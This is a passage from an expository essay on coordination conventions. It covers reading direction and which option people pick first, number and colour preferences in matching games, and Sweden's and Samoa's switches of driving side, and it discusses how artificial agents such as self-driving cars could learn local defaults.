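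The upper left led by only eight students in Israel. If the two corners were equally popular, one of them would have a lead of that size about 40% of the time. A larger sample might therefore put the upper right ahead, but probably by no more than about 10 points, which is roughly the most the agent could lose by sticking to the upper left.

Right-to-left reading can't explain why only 18% of Abitbol's participants chose that corner. Just 9% placed themselves in his Middle Eastern group, and the cultural groups did not differ significantly on this question (p = 0.384). The way he asked it may have mattered more, because participants saw the grid on one page of the survey, then had to remember their square and mark it on the next. Even so, 18% is nearly three times what random choice would produce.

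### Where readers begin

Zuckerman and colleagues suggested that writing direction had drawn some of their students to the upper right, but they had no left-to-right readers for comparison. Psychologists have tested the general idea more thoroughly, mostly by asking people to put things in order.

Tversky (2011) describes an experiment she published with Kugelmass and Winter in 1991. English-speaking Americans, Hebrew-speaking Israelis and Arabic-speaking Israelis, from four-year-olds to adults, placed stickers on a square page. To see how they arranged events in time, the experimenter put down a sticker for lunch and asked them to add stickers for breakfast and dinner. English speakers usually went from left to right and Arabic speakers from right to left, while Hebrew speakers were split. Tversky points out that Hebrew words run from right to left but numbers and the strokes of Hebrew letters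 run from left to right, and that Hebrew speakers see a good deal of Western text.

The participants also placed stickers for amounts of sweets and for television programmes they liked more or less. Reading direction made no difference here. All three groups were equally likely to put the larger amount or the better programme on the left, on the right or at the top, and they avoided putting it at the bottom. Reading direction therefore seems to matter when people think of things as a sequence. Someone who looks for the "first" square in a grid is treating the grid as a page of text, unlike someone who looks for a corner or a diagonal.

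Ouellet, Santiago and colleagues (2010) report that in 1981 Nachson asked people to reproduce a row of objects from memory. English speakers more often worked from left to right, Arabic speakers tended to work from right to left, and Hebrew speakers again fell somewhere between the two.

Counting is closer to the grid puzzle, because a person counting objects has to choose where to begin. In *Up or down?*, Göbel (2015) asked people in Britain and Hong Kong to count four coins arranged in a square, pointing to each one. Most text in Hong Kong runs from left to right, but some runs down the page in columns that start at the top right. Of the 90 British adults, 89% started with the top-left coin, as did 82% of the 99 Hong Kong adults.

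Göbel then had Cantonese-speaking students in Britain read a page of Chinese before they counted 36 circles in a six-by-six grid. Among the 87 whose counts Göbel analysed, 96% of those who had read across the page began at the top left. Of those who had read down the page, 64% still began there and the rest began at the top right, so one page of text had shifted nearly a third of the readers. The Israeli students may also have had two reading habits, with recent experience deciding which one they used. If so, an agent might predict an Israeli partner's square better from the language on the screen than from the partner's nationality.

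Young children are an exception. Göbel also tested four- and five-year-olds, 71 in Britain and 85 in Hong Kong. Of the British children, 73% started with one of the two bottom coins, most often the right one, while 72% of the Hong Kong children started at the top left. Göbel notes that children in Hong Kong begin learning to write at about three, much earlier than British children, and suggests that the British children were following their experience of the physical world, in which piles grow upwards. An agent for adults could use the same defaults in both places, but if children choose in matching games as they do when counting, a toy that played such games would need different ones.

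Shaki, Fischer and Göbel (2012), in *Direction counts*, compared adults who read from left to right, from right to left, in both directions or not at all. Counting direction followed reading direction, and the adults who could not read had no preferred direction. Pitt, Ferrigno and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial concepts of number, size, and time in an indigenous culture*, asked 96 Tsimane' adults, farmers and foragers in the Bolivian Amazon with little schooling, to arrange blocks by number of dots and by height. The Tsimane' tended to put the blocks in order, but were as likely to order them from right to left as from left to right. All 18 American adults ordered them from left to right. A second group of 60 Tsimane' arranged pictures by size, number and age, and had no preferred direction from side to side, up and down, or front to back. An agent that picks the leftmost option because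 it comes "first" is relying on a rule that partners like these don't share.

Pitt and colleagues show that the habit is learned, but children start learning it before they can read. Shaki and colleagues found that children as young as three counted in the direction usual in their culture. According to *How number-space relationships are assessed before formal schooling*, Hebrew-speaking preschoolers count from right to left, so the mixed habits of Hebrew-speaking adults may come from later schooling in numerals and English. Preferences about the order of events appear later. In *Children gradually construct spatial representations of temporal events*, 513 English-speaking children chose between picture sequences illustrating a story, and they did not prefer the left-to-right version until at least the age of five.

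Reading itself is one cause. *Can mirror-reading reverse the flow of time?* reports an experiment with Dutch speakers, who normally respond fastest to phrases about the past with a left-hand button. Those who read the instructions and phrases in mirror-reversed Dutch responded fastest with the right-hand button.

### How well the findings hold up

Many later experiments measure reaction times, and their results are less consistent. English readers usually respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right, as though numbers ran along a line from left to right. Zebian (2005) found the reverse in people who read only Arabic, a weaker reversal in people who read both Arabic and English, and no effect in Arabic speakers who could read only numerals. Shaki, Fischer and Petrusic, in *Reading habits for both words and numbers contribute to the SNARC effect*, also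 found a reversal among Palestinians and no reliable effect among Israelis.

Lopiccolo and Chang (2021), in *Cultural factors weaken but do not reverse left-to-right spatial biases*, had 150 people in Jordan and the United States compare sets of objects instead of written numbers. The left-to-right effect was weaker but not reversed in people who read only Arabic, though that group had only 21 people, so the experiment could have missed a small reversal. *Spatial–numerical association of response code effect as a window* reports that Hebrew readers show a left-to-right effect once researchers reduce another effect that masks it.

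Experiments on time agree better, though not on every measure. In *Cross‐Cultural Differences in Mental Representations of Time*, English speakers judged that a picture showed an earlier moment faster with a left-hand key, and Hebrew speakers did so faster with a right-hand key. *Writing direction influences the spatial representations of past* compared 62 Russian speakers with 62 Hebrew speakers as they listened to verbs in the past or future tense. Their eye movements followed the direction of their script, but the tense did not significantly affect how quickly they responded to a mark on the screen.

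Right-to-left readers thus show smaller and less regular effects than left-to-right readers. *Asymmetric practices of reading and writing shape visuospatial attention and discrimination* suggests that this is likely because right-to-left readers often see Western layouts, while people in the West almost never see layouts that run the other way. This helps an agent that always starts at the top left, since Hebrew readers, and Arabic readers who also know English, will often know that habit too. People who read only a right-to-left script are the most likely to favour the upper right, and the Israeli students were not such a group. Designers who expect such partners should test the grid with them before choosing a corner.

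### The order of the options

Position also matters when the options are words in a sentence. Zuckerman and colleagues asked the coin question in both orders, and heads fell from 77% of choices (23 of 30) when it came first to 45% (13 of 29) when it came second. A gap this large would occur by chance only once or twice in a hundred such experiments. The results fit a simple sum in which heads starts at 50%, gains about 11 points for being heads, and gains or loses about 16 for coming first or second. Zuckerman and colleagues suggest that heads keeps some advantage even in second place because English speakers normally say it first.

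Across both versions, an agent that always chose heads would have matched 36 of the 59 people, and one that always chose whichever side came first would have matched 39. The difference is too small to favour either rule. But the order has a larger effect when people play each other. By the formula for match rates, two people who both hear "Heads or tails?" match 64% of the time. If one hears "Heads or tails?" and the other "Tails or heads?", they match 47% of the time, slightly less often than if both tossed a coin. Software that shuffles the options separately for each user, a common precaution in surveys, therefore removes a cue the users could have shared.

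Listing order complicates another of Schelling's puzzles, in which people choose from a row of six numbers that starts with 7, 100 and 13. Schelling's respondents and Abitbol's participants mostly chose one of these three. But many people like the number 7, which is also first in the row, so the puzzle cannot show whether people chose it for its popularity or its position.

People who read different scripts can disagree about which option is first, so the rule "choose the first" can lead them to different choices. *Literacy overrides effects of animacy* reports that when German-speaking adults named two pictures side by side, they almost always began with the one on the left, while Arabic speakers tended to begin on the right. The Israeli students who apparently preferred the right-hand square in the circle-assignment game may have had a similar habit.

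A designer who controls the layout can avoid much of this problem by putting the options in a column. Tversky notes that most scripts begin at the top of the page, whichever way their lines run. In Göbel's first experiment, 92% of the British adults and 94% of the Hong Kong adults started at one of the top coins. However, the top of a column can stand for the most as well as the first, as in a league table, where the player in position 1 has the most points. A column therefore works best when the options have no amounts attached, as with names or colours.

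### Liking a number and expecting it

When people tried to write the same positive number as a partner, two-fifths wrote 1, both in Schelling's sample and in the experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden. Geurts (2015) lists the most common answers from Mehta's matching group and from the group that chose freely. The next table shows them beside Abitbol's results.

| Number | Mehta's participants, free choice | Mehta's participants, trying to match | Abitbol's participants, trying to match |
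|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 40.0% | 8% |
| 2 | 10.2% | 11.1% | 14% |
| 7 | 11.4% | 14.4% | 16% |

Few people pick 1 when choosing a number freely, but many pick it when they have to match someone else's choice. People choosing freely pick 7 more often than 1, but they don't pick 7 much more often when trying to match.

Participants also chose colours differently when they were trying to match a partner. Among those who chose freely, 39% wrote blue and 33% wrote red. Among those trying to match, 59% wrote red and 28% wrote blue. An agent that relied on a survey of favourite colours would say blue and match fewer than half as many partners as one that said red. When asked to name a year, participants who chose freely most often wrote 1971 (8%), perhaps because many of them were born around then. Among those trying to match, 61% wrote 1990.

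Abitbol's participants answered more like the people who chose freely, although he asked them to match. Their most common answer was 7, followed by 2, and only 8% chose 1. If some of them reasoned as Mehta's matching group did and the rest wrote a number they liked, then as a rough estimate about one in ten were reasoning. People from other countries might instead be less inclined to use the rule "take the smallest", but his cultural groups did not differ significantly on this question (p = 0.567). The unsupervised online survey may also have contributed to the low share for 1.

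An agent that said 1 would match 40% of Mehta's matching group and 8% of Abitbol's participants. If it said 7, it would match 14% and 16%. It should therefore say 1 unless more than about three-quarters of its partners are like Abitbol's participants. For this puzzle, whether partners are trying to match matters more than which country they come from.

Almost all studies of the preference for 7 measure what people like. *A short note on number preference* reports that people usually prefer 7 to the other digits, at least in Europe and the United States, and that researchers have proposed cognitive and cultural explanations. IFLScience's *Is the blue seven phenomenon real?* describes a 1972 report in which 533 American schoolchildren wrote down a digit and a colour, and chose 7 and blue most often. Researchers found similar results among male university students in Kenya in 1976 and in Australia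 in 1978, where participants knew about the bias beforehand. Later research raised doubts about how universal the preference is.

The Independent's *Global survey finds that seven is probably our favourite number* describes a much larger online survey, in which the mathematician Alex Bellos asked more than 44,000 respondents about their emotional connection with numbers. Seven came first, followed by 3, 8, 4 and 5. Online surveys like this attract people who already care about numbers, and a worldwide ranking can hide differences between countries. Many Chinese speakers avoid 4, for example, because it sounds like the word for death, yet 4 came fourth overall.

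Lottery players also tend to choose similar numbers (Wolff, 2021), but their choices are a poor guide to what people would pick in a matching game. Players who pick the same winning numbers usually have to share the prize, so they have a reason to avoid numbers they expect others to choose. Those who choose popular numbers anyway are probably following their own preferences.

Wolff (2017) proposes an account of when such preferences affect games. Players first use team reasoning to look for what would work best for the pair. If that gives no answer, they choose their "lucky number", the option they would pick in a lottery. Some then consider whether that choice makes sense if other people do the same and tend to have the same lucky numbers, and choose at random if it does not. In a matching game, shared lucky numbers help, so players who reason this far have no reason to abandon them.

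On this account, lucky numbers should have little effect on the puzzle that asks for any positive number, because the pair can already settle on the smallest one. They would matter more when two people must choose the same room from several in the middle of a corridor. In Hong Kong, where 8 is well known to be lucky, both might choose room 18. Someone who doesn't believe the superstition could also choose 18, knowing that the other person has heard of it. A private preference for a number, even a strong one, would not help them choose the same room.

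## Traffic sides and other defaults that belong to a place

Choosing a side of the road is also a matching game, since neither side is better as long as everyone uses the same one. Mistakes matter far more than in the grid puzzle, because a single mismatch can kill someone. Ticking the upper-left square is the best single answer for both Schelling's respondents and the Israeli students, so an agent can always do it, but a car that always keeps left matches nearly every driver in Britain and almost none in France.

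Drivers also have to agree much more closely than players do. Agreement of 99.9% would be very high for any matching game described so far. But if 99.9% of a country's drivers kept to the same side, one oncoming car in every thousand would be on a collision course, and a driver on a busy road can pass a thousand cars in an hour. Roads are usable because the real figure is much closer to 100%.

With agreement this strong, neutral tie-breaking is useless, and choosing one side for the whole world would fail with everybody in the countries that use the other. A fixed target for each territory works, and the agent only needs to know which territory it is in.

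An artificial agent doesn't need to know who its partner is to follow a default that belongs to a place. When two British drivers meet on a road in France, both keep right, although both grew up keeping left and may be able to tell from the number plates that the other is British. Each expects the other to drive as people do in France. A car that identified the oncoming driver as British and moved left to suit them would cause a crash. In Lewis's terms, the population that has the convention is whoever is using the roads there.

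A partner's old habit matters mainly when they slip back into it. Suppose a visitor has drifted onto the wrong side of the road and is heading for a self-driving car. If the visitor notices, they will probably swerve back to the correct side, and a car that had changed sides to avoid them would be in their way again. Changing sides helps only if the visitor is more likely to carry on than to correct the mistake, while braking helps in either case.

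### How the sides came to differ

*Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, an account of Sweden's 1967 switch by the American highway official Baldwin, calls the origins of keeping left or right "clouded in antiquity". Baldwin thinks that right-handedness, though common to most people, led different countries to choose different sides. A rider may have wanted his sword hand free. Later, coachmen who drove from a seat on the coach kept left, while postilions, who rode one of the horses, kept right. The earliest law Baldwin knew of dates from 1736, in Saxony, but Popular Science dates a Swedish ordinance on left-hand traffic to 1734.

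When cars arrived, traffic already kept to the left in some countries and to the right in others. Several countries later switched, including Portugal in 1929, Argentina in 1945 and Ethiopia in 1964. Each had an interest in matching its neighbours, or the countries it bought cars from, but had to pay for the change. In Sweden, the estimated cost rose quickly. According to Baldwin, officials put it at $3.2 million in 1943, $5.4 million in 1946 and $43 million in 1959. By 1967 the estimate was $120 million, about 5% of what the country spent on motor transport in a year. Some of the rise must be inflation, but there was also more to convert each time.

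In a 1955 referendum, 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament voted almost six to one in 1963 to switch anyway, largely because traffic across Sweden's borders was growing and all its neighbours drove on the right. About two months after the switch, 57% of Swedes approved of it and 20% opposed it. Baldwin wonders whether they were only accepting the inevitable. The shift in opinion is also what we would expect if people care less about which side they drive on than about driving on the same side as everybody else.

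### Crashes in Sweden

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right at 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967. The authorities stopped traffic for five hours in most of the country and for 28 hours in Stockholm. They also lowered speed limits, from 50 to 40 km/h in towns. Nearly 150,000 volunteers stood at busy crossings to help pedestrians.

According to Popular Science, people reported 157 accidents nationwide on the day of the switch, far fewer than on a typical day. Baldwin reports that over the first two months, fatal accidents were much rarer than usual for the season and the total number of accidents was about average. Injuries to people on bicycles and mopeds were above average for the first few weeks. Sweden recorded 1,077 road deaths in 1967, compared with 1,313 in 1965, but this 18% fall is weak evidence about the effect of driving on the right, because only the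 last four months of 1967 came after the switch.

Extra caution probably explains much of the early success. Christina Rudin-Brown, a transport safety researcher quoted by Popular Science, points out that a Swede who turned onto the wrong side that week would have met drivers who half expected it. Drivers don't expect the same mistake from a lone tourist.

Swedish drivers' caution after the switch wore off. The Adam Smith Institute's *When Sweden switched driving lanes*, a blog post by a British think tank, reports that motor insurance claims fell by 40% at first, and that accidents returned to their old level within six weeks and were back where they had started by 1969. The post concludes that the safety gains did not justify the switch. But the number of cars was growing, so the same number of accidents meant less risk for each car. Popular Science notes that deaths rose again in the following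 years while deaths per 100,000 cars kept falling.

Deaths per car might have fallen without the switch, so the useful comparison is with a Sweden that had always driven on the right. Roesel (2017), in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, made this comparison with a version of the synthetic control method, which builds a stand-in for one country from a weighted mixture of others. Researchers normally choose the weights so that the mixture matches the country before a change, then compare the two afterwards. Roesel reversed the order, matching on accident figures from after 1967, when Sweden and the other countries all drove on the right, and then comparing Sweden with its stand-in during the years when it still drove on the left.

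He found that driving on the right lowered the risk of deaths, injuries and accidents by about 30%. An earlier switch would have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966, or nearly 300 a year. He later told Popular Science that driving on the left raised the risk by one-third, which is equivalent to a slightly smaller reduction of 25% from driving on the right.

Before the switch, Swedish drivers already agreed on which side to use, but almost all their cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits right-hand traffic. Trade and customer demand had made this the usual design. When these cars were driven on the left, the driver sat next to the kerb and could not see past the vehicle in front without pulling out. A population can therefore coordinate almost perfectly and still have serious problems because its equipment suits somebody else's convention.

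According to Popular Science, Roesel attributes the improvement to the switch itself rather than to lower speeds or other new safety measures. His estimate could still include some benefit from matching the neighbours, because the switch put Sweden's traffic on the side that suited its cars and on the side its neighbours used at the same time.

### Crashes in Samoa

Samoa switched from driving on the right to driving on the left on 7 September 2009, to make it easier to import cheap cars from Australia and New Zealand. The Supreme Court of Samoa (2009), which ruled on a challenge to the switch ten days before it happened, counted 14,541 left-hand-drive vehicles out of 18,789, or 77%. Left-hand-drive vehicles suit driving on the right, so the switch left most of Samoa's cars mismatched to the road until people replaced them, whereas Sweden's switch had corrected such a mismatch.

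Roesel's estimate gives a rough idea of the harm to expect. Suppose a car built for the other side has one-third more risk, and all cars cover the same distance. Before the switch, 23% of Samoan vehicles were on the wrong side for their steering wheel, and afterwards 77% were:

risk before = 1 + 0.23 × ⅓ ≈ 1.08

risk after = 1 + 0.77 × ⅓ ≈ 1.26

The rise is about 17%. Samoa had 97 road deaths over the five years to 2008, about 19 a year, so the mismatch would add around three deaths a year. Chance alone typically moves an annual total of 19 up or down by about four, which would hide an effect of this size.

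All the experts who testified accepted that the switch would increase accidents, and the judge agreed. He was not persuaded that it would increase deaths, because accidents and deaths had seldom risen or fallen together in the previous five years. He also noted that about one in five fatal accidents involved pedestrians crossing the road and about one in three involved drunk drivers, and he thought neither had much to do with the side people drove on. Sweden's experience suggests that he was wrong about pedestrians. Before Sweden's switch, planners photographed people stepping off the kerb, and 70% looked right first while 15% looked left. Nearly two months after the switch, about twice as many pedestrians looked the wrong way first as before.

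The judgment also linked driving left-hand-drive cars on the left to a rise in head-on collisions after Sweden's switch. That combination cannot have caused the rise, because the switch ended it.

Samoa's switch day was quiet, and The Independent reported no crashes. But *Road deaths declared a public health "crisis"*, by the Samoa Observer's editor (Lesa, 2017), names 2009 as the worst year on record, with more than 50 people killed. That is over two and a half times the court's earlier average, and far more than chance or badly placed steering wheels could explain. However, eight months of 2009 came before the switch, and Lesa does not say when the deaths happened. The court used compensation claims because it had found the police figures unsatisfactory, so the two totals may not count the same things.

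Other reports point the opposite way. A year after the switch, the correspondent for the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ said that careless driving, not the change, had caused most of the crashes since then. As the court had already pointed out, the two are hard to separate, because a driver who forgets which side to use is also being careless. ARRB's *10 years since the Samoan road switch* (2019) calls the switch a success, but the Samoan government had hired ARRB, an Australian research body, to review its plans.

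*Samoa switches sides*, in Transport Business, reports that the government had also cut speed limits by 10 miles an hour. The Samoa Land Transport Authority's *Revocation Notice of Speed Limits* (2010) shows that the special limits lasted from two weeks before the switch until nearly a year after it. Comparing that year with earlier ones therefore mixes the effect of changing sides with the effect of slower driving, so Samoa doesn't provide a usable estimate of how many deaths a switch causes. Sweden's figures are a much better guide.

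### Visitors and old habits

Visitors from a country that drives on the other side have to make the same switch without the help of volunteers or publicity. Before 1967, Swedish researchers studied accidents involving Swedish vehicles abroad and foreign vehicles in Sweden. Both kinds of accident were rising faster than the number of vehicles crossing the border, and the researchers assumed the difference in traffic rules was responsible.

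That assumption needs a comparison they don't seem to have made. Visitors also misread signs, get lost and drive tired, whichever side they are used to. A fair test would compare visitors who had to change sides with visitors to the same country who did not, such as French and Irish drivers in Britain, per mile driven.

Press figures on crashes are also a poor measure of how often visitors drive on the wrong side of the road. Salon's *Whose side of the road are you on?* (2009) repeats a claim from the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, that up to 30 people a year die in Britain in collisions with left-hand-drive lorries from abroad. Many of these collisions happen when a lorry pulls out and hits a car in its blind spot. The lorry driver is then on the correct side of the road, and the problem is again a vehicle built for the other side. Salon also reports that about 350 people a year are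 involved in fatal wrong-way crashes in the United States, but few drivers there are used to keeping left, and many of these crashes involve alcohol.

The Swedish planners found in simulations that drivers who went from left-hand to right-hand traffic and back made more mistakes on their return than drivers who had stayed on the left. Swedes who had driven abroad reported similar problems in a questionnaire. The planners decided not to train people in right-hand driving before the switch, since the training might do more harm than good. Visitors to a country that drives on the other side may therefore also make more mistakes after they return home.

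In simulated driving, drivers who changed both sides and environment made fewer errors than those who changed sides on familiar roads, but more when they returned to the familiar environment. People seem to attach the habit partly to the place. This would help tourists on obviously foreign roads and put Swedes most at risk on the streets they knew best. In a survey after Sweden's switch, the average driver admitted slipping back to the left at least once. One psychologist expected that some people in Sweden might still react the old way until 2020.

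### Local habits that do not follow the driving side

Some other traffic rules change with the side people drive on. When Sweden switched sides, drivers who had given way to vehicles from the left had to start giving way to vehicles from the right. But Australians drive on the left and, like Swedes now, give way to the right at junctions without signs. Most American states let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping. A designer who mirrored this rule for Britain would produce a car that illegally turned left through red lights.

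Unwritten habits follow the driving side even less. People in London drive on the left but stand on the right of escalators. In Tokyo people usually stand on the left and in Osaka on the right, although all of Japan drives on the left. The relevant population can therefore be a single city or railway system. A delivery robot that used traffic law to decide which side to stand on would be right in Tokyo but wrong in London.

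When two people meet on a pavement, there is often no rule about which way to step. Both may step to the same side, then both correct at once. A mismatch usually delays them by a second or two, and both can see it happening and try again, so a pavement can tolerate a much weaker default than a road. Suppose 70% of people in a city step to the right. A robot that steps right will need a second attempt with the other 30%. That would be unacceptable from a car but is bearable at walking speed, particularly if the robot then stands still and lets the person choose.

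Signals between drivers are more dangerous, because a misreading can make both of them go. British drivers often flash their headlights to let someone else through, while in many countries a flash means that the flashing driver is coming through. A self-driving car that treats every flash as an invitation will sometimes pull out in front of a driver who meant the opposite. The language models that could not agree whether a light meant a cat or a dog had the same problem, but with less serious consequences.

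Gap-taking, or how long a gap a driver waits for before pulling into traffic, varies by degree. Suppose drivers in one city pull out when they have four seconds and drivers in another wait for six. A car that waits for six seconds in the first city annoys the people behind it. A car that goes at four seconds in the second forces others to brake, because they did not expect it to move. Waiting too long is usually the less harmful mistake, so a designer without local data can reasonably choose the longer gap for both cities. But the driver behind may assume the car is about to go, and hit it from behind.

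Light switches are a much milder case. In the United States, up normally turns a light on, and in Britain down does. Ergonomists call the way most people in a group expect a control to work a population stereotype. As with driving, the right default depends on the place, because builders wire switches for local people. A wrong guess takes one extra press to correct, and the light shows the result at once, so a household robot can simply try the switch. The stereotype matters more when the result is slow or hidden, as with some levers on machines that British and American operators share. The designer should print the word "on" next to such a lever, just as a written date is better with the month spelled out.

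### Self-driving cars in a new country

Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first self-driving taxis in September 2026, according to Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). Such taxis already run in many American cities. In London, a person still sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) calls the city's dense layout and many roundabouts Uber's biggest real-world challenge yet.

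The London launch cannot show how well self-driving software adapts to a new country. Wayve is based in Britain, so it started with driving on the left. When the driver takes over in time, this also prevents failures that would show what the software still has to learn. The companies could report how often the driver takes over at places where British rules differ from those elsewhere, which would be more informative than crash figures.

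When Sweden switched the side of the road it drove on, its planners had to work out what else had to change. Baldwin's account can serve as a checklist for a car that makes the same switch.

| Part of driving | What Sweden did or found |
|---|---|
| Side of the road | Reversed |
| Giving way | From vehicles on the left to vehicles on the right |
| Signs and signals | About 220,000 signs new or replaced, about 800 signals revised |
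| Headlamps | Asymmetrical lamps had to be changed |
| Where pedestrians look first | Needed to reverse, but many kept the old habit |
| Position of vehicles across the road | Much the same in Sweden as in right-driving Denmark |
| Time taken to overtake | The same on both sides |
| Distance taken to overtake | Shorter in right-hand traffic |

Which side of the road to drive on is the easiest local default for a self-driving car to learn, since it can look up the law. Even without doing so, if 99.9% of drivers keep to the local side, a car that first thought both sides equally likely would be 99.9% sure after seeing one oncoming vehicle. Lerer and Peysakhovich's simulated drivers needed only 20 recorded actions to pick the correct side, but their simulated roads had no headlight signals or local ways of merging.

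A developer with recordings from a country that drives on the right can start by flipping the images and steering from left to right, so that they resemble driving on the left. A model could learn lane-keeping well enough from the flipped recordings, along with things that barely differ between countries, such as how long a car takes to stop. But the writing on signs would be backwards, and flipped American recordings would show cars turning left at red lights. They would also include American habits about when to let other drivers in, and there is no reason to expect those habits to be right for London or Tokyo.

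How much local data an agent needs to learn these habits depends mainly on how rarely they come up. If one kind of dispute over who goes first happens once in a hundred hours of driving, collecting 30 examples takes about 3,000 hours. Cornelisse and colleagues trained cars with 30 minutes of human driving, and the cars had few collisions. A similar method might work with half an hour of recordings from a new country, but those recordings would probably contain no example of such a dispute.

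Unlike Swedish drivers, software that follows written rules has no old reflex to fall back on, because a company can make it check its location before every decision. But a neural network trained mostly on right-hand traffic and then adjusted for the left might revert to the right where local cues are missing, such as on an empty, unmarked road at night. Developers should test for this separately, because ordinary daytime traffic would hide it.

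### Places full of visitors

A road is a good place to use the local default because nearly everyone on it, visitor or not, follows that default. Other shared spaces are less clear-cut. Take a robot that carries luggage through an airport. Suppose 90% of local people step to the right when they meet someone, while only 30% of visitors would do so at home. Let *m* be the share of local people in the crowd and *v* the share of visitors who know the local habit and follow it as closely as the locals do. The share of people who step right is then:

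0.9*m* + (1 − *m*)(0.3 + 0.6*v*)

If no visitors adapt, stepping right is the better choice only when local people make up more than a third of the crowd, which may well not be the case in an international terminal. If more than a third of the visitors adapt, more than half of all visitors will step right, so stepping right is better however few local people there are. This is why two British drivers in France can rely on French rules even when there are no French drivers around.

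An airport differs from a motorway mostly in *v*, because a passenger who has just landed may not know which side people there pass on. The airport's operators can raise *v* by painting arrows on the floor. Samoa painted arrows on its main roads before the switch, and the judge thought they were probably among the most useful reminders drivers had.

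## Can an agent tell which defaults its partner has?

An agent can look for evidence of its partner's defaults in the group that the person claims or seems to belong to, in the language and setting of the exchange, and in the person's own earlier choices. It needs this evidence when there is no rule or sign to follow. A car can look up which side of the road to use, and arrows on an airport floor guide passengers from anywhere. But when a call drops, whether a phone assistant should ring back depends on what that caller expects, and the caller may come from anywhere.

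An agent that predicts a person's defaults from their group has to identify the group and know what its members usually choose. The earlier result that the agent must guess the group correctly about 78% of the time assumed that it already knew what each group chose. People often misjudge what a group's members choose even when they know which group they are dealing with.

### Predicting players in another country

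Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, ran online experiments with over 1,000 people, mostly from India and the United States. Two players each chose one of three ways to divide some money, and earned nothing unless they chose the same one. *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), a press release about the study, gives the payoffs in cents:

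| Both players choose | First player earns | Second player earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The equal split | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| The split that favours the first player | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| The split that favours the second player | 20 | 50 | 70 |

The options in this game pay different amounts, so it is not a matching game. The unequal splits pay more in total, but the players have to agree on who takes the smaller share. Ideas about fairness and who should give way may therefore influence their choice, whereas such ideas have no bearing on a choice between heads and tails.

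Most players chose the equal split. Players in India chose an unequal one significantly more often than players in the United States, sometimes even the one that gave them 20 cents. Jackson's explanation is that someone who expects their partner to choose the split that gives the partner 50 cents will accept 20, since players get nothing if their choices don't match. Prompting players to choose an unequal split also had a stronger effect in India. Thirty cents buys more in India, which might have made players there take the game more seriously, but it doesn't change the relative payoffs of the three splits.

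The players also predicted what others would do, more accurately for their own population. Players in India could usually predict that others in India would choose an unequal split, but wrongly expected the same of Americans. Americans expected players in India to choose as Americans did. Jackson said that players would "project their own culture onto the other culture". Clark's Columbia students who could name General Haig made a milder version of this mistake by overestimating how many others could.

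Pairs from the same country matched significantly more often than mixed pairs and earned more. The gap might be smaller in a matching game, where players have no reason to disagree about what is fair.

A player who projects their own defaults onto a partner is in effect following a fixed target without having chosen one. An agent can avoid this if its designers have data from both countries, but a team that tests its product only in its own country will make the same mistake as the players.

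When the payoffs differ, the designer has to decide whose earnings count before the agent can use data on how often people choose each option. Suppose that 45% of an agent's partners choose the equal split of 30 cents each, 40% choose the split that gives them 50 cents and the agent 20, and 15% choose the reverse. The pair earns nothing unless both choose the same split. The equal split earns the pair 0.45 × 60 = 27 cents on average, and letting the partner have the 50 earns it 0.40 × 70 = 28. The agent's own average earnings are higher with the equal split, at 13.5 cents compared with 8.

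### Groups smaller than a country

An agent may also be wrong to group partners by country. In the games with circles and squares, Mizrahi and colleagues found that nationality barely improved predictions that already accounted for each student's habits. The 14 graduate students who chose piles that needed no turn did so because several of them worked in robotics, a group defined by occupation rather than country.

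Zuckerman and colleagues had expected those students to do the opposite. They thought computer scientists would count steps and choose the nearest pile, because the instructions ruled out diagonal moves. The researchers were computer scientists themselves, and they learned the reason for the students' choices only by interviewing some of them afterwards. An agent that had correctly identified every student as a computer scientist could have made the same wrong prediction.

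The students had an advantage over the researchers because they knew their classmates. Zuckerman and colleagues conclude that the more people know about a partner, the better they can narrow their choices to what both have in common. If so, people who know each other well should match more often than strangers.

Gächter, Starmer and colleagues (2021), in *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant*, tested this with 308 candidates on a four-week officer training course in the Swiss Army. The army had assigned them at random to classes of about 25, who lived and trained together. Each candidate received a booklet with a photograph of a partner, either a classmate or someone they had probably never met. On a seven-point scale of closeness, candidates rated classmates 3.96 on average and strangers 2.47.

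In three open games, the candidates wrote down any positive number, any year or any Swiss town, and a match earned them 30 Swiss francs. In three closed games, they chose one of three slices of a pie, and the bottom slice was white. The table shows the most common answers in the first of the study's two waves. It leaves out the two closed games in which the slices paid different amounts.

| Game | Partner is a classmate | Partner is a stranger |
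|---|---|---|
| Any number | 1 (23%) | 7 (22%) |
| Any year | 2016 (65%) | 2016 (48%) |
| Any Swiss town | Bern (63%) | Bern (63%) |
| Slice of pie, equal payoffs | White (52%) | White (67%) |

In the year game, closeness raised the chance that two candidates gave the same answer from 24% to 43%, but the gain disappeared in the second wave. With the pie, closeness reduced the chance of a match from 52% to 40%. It made no reliable difference in the other open games. It also did not help when the white slice paid less than the others, where candidates did little better than chance with either kind of partner.

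Gächter and colleagues suggest that closeness can hurt coordination by giving people more options to consider. Two classmates from the same small town might both think of the town, then wonder whether the other will write its name or Bern. An assistant that has read years of its user's messages has the same problem. It knows the user's home town, birthday and favourite restaurant, but the user doesn't know which of these the assistant will consider relevant.

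The study probably misses some of the benefits of knowing a partner. The researchers calculated the chance of a match by comparing each candidate's answer with those of other candidates in the same condition, excluding the partner in the photograph. If two friends both wrote the name of their home town, this would count as a failure unless other people had written it too. This method can therefore detect a change in which answers are popular, but not what Clark calls personal common ground.

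For an agent that meets many people, the popular answers matter more. In three of the four games in the table, the best answer is the same for classmates and strangers. In the number game, so few people choose the leading answers that picking the wrong one would barely reduce the chance of matching. *The differential impact of friendship on cooperative and competitive coordination* compared friends with strangers in two games with unequal payoffs and also found that the effect of friendship depended on the game.

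### Does repeated play repair a mismatch?

An agent that meets the same person again can watch what they choose. In the earlier calculation, two choices of option 2 were enough for the agent to switch, assuming that people keep choosing the same way whatever happens to them. But people may change their choices in response to a mismatch.

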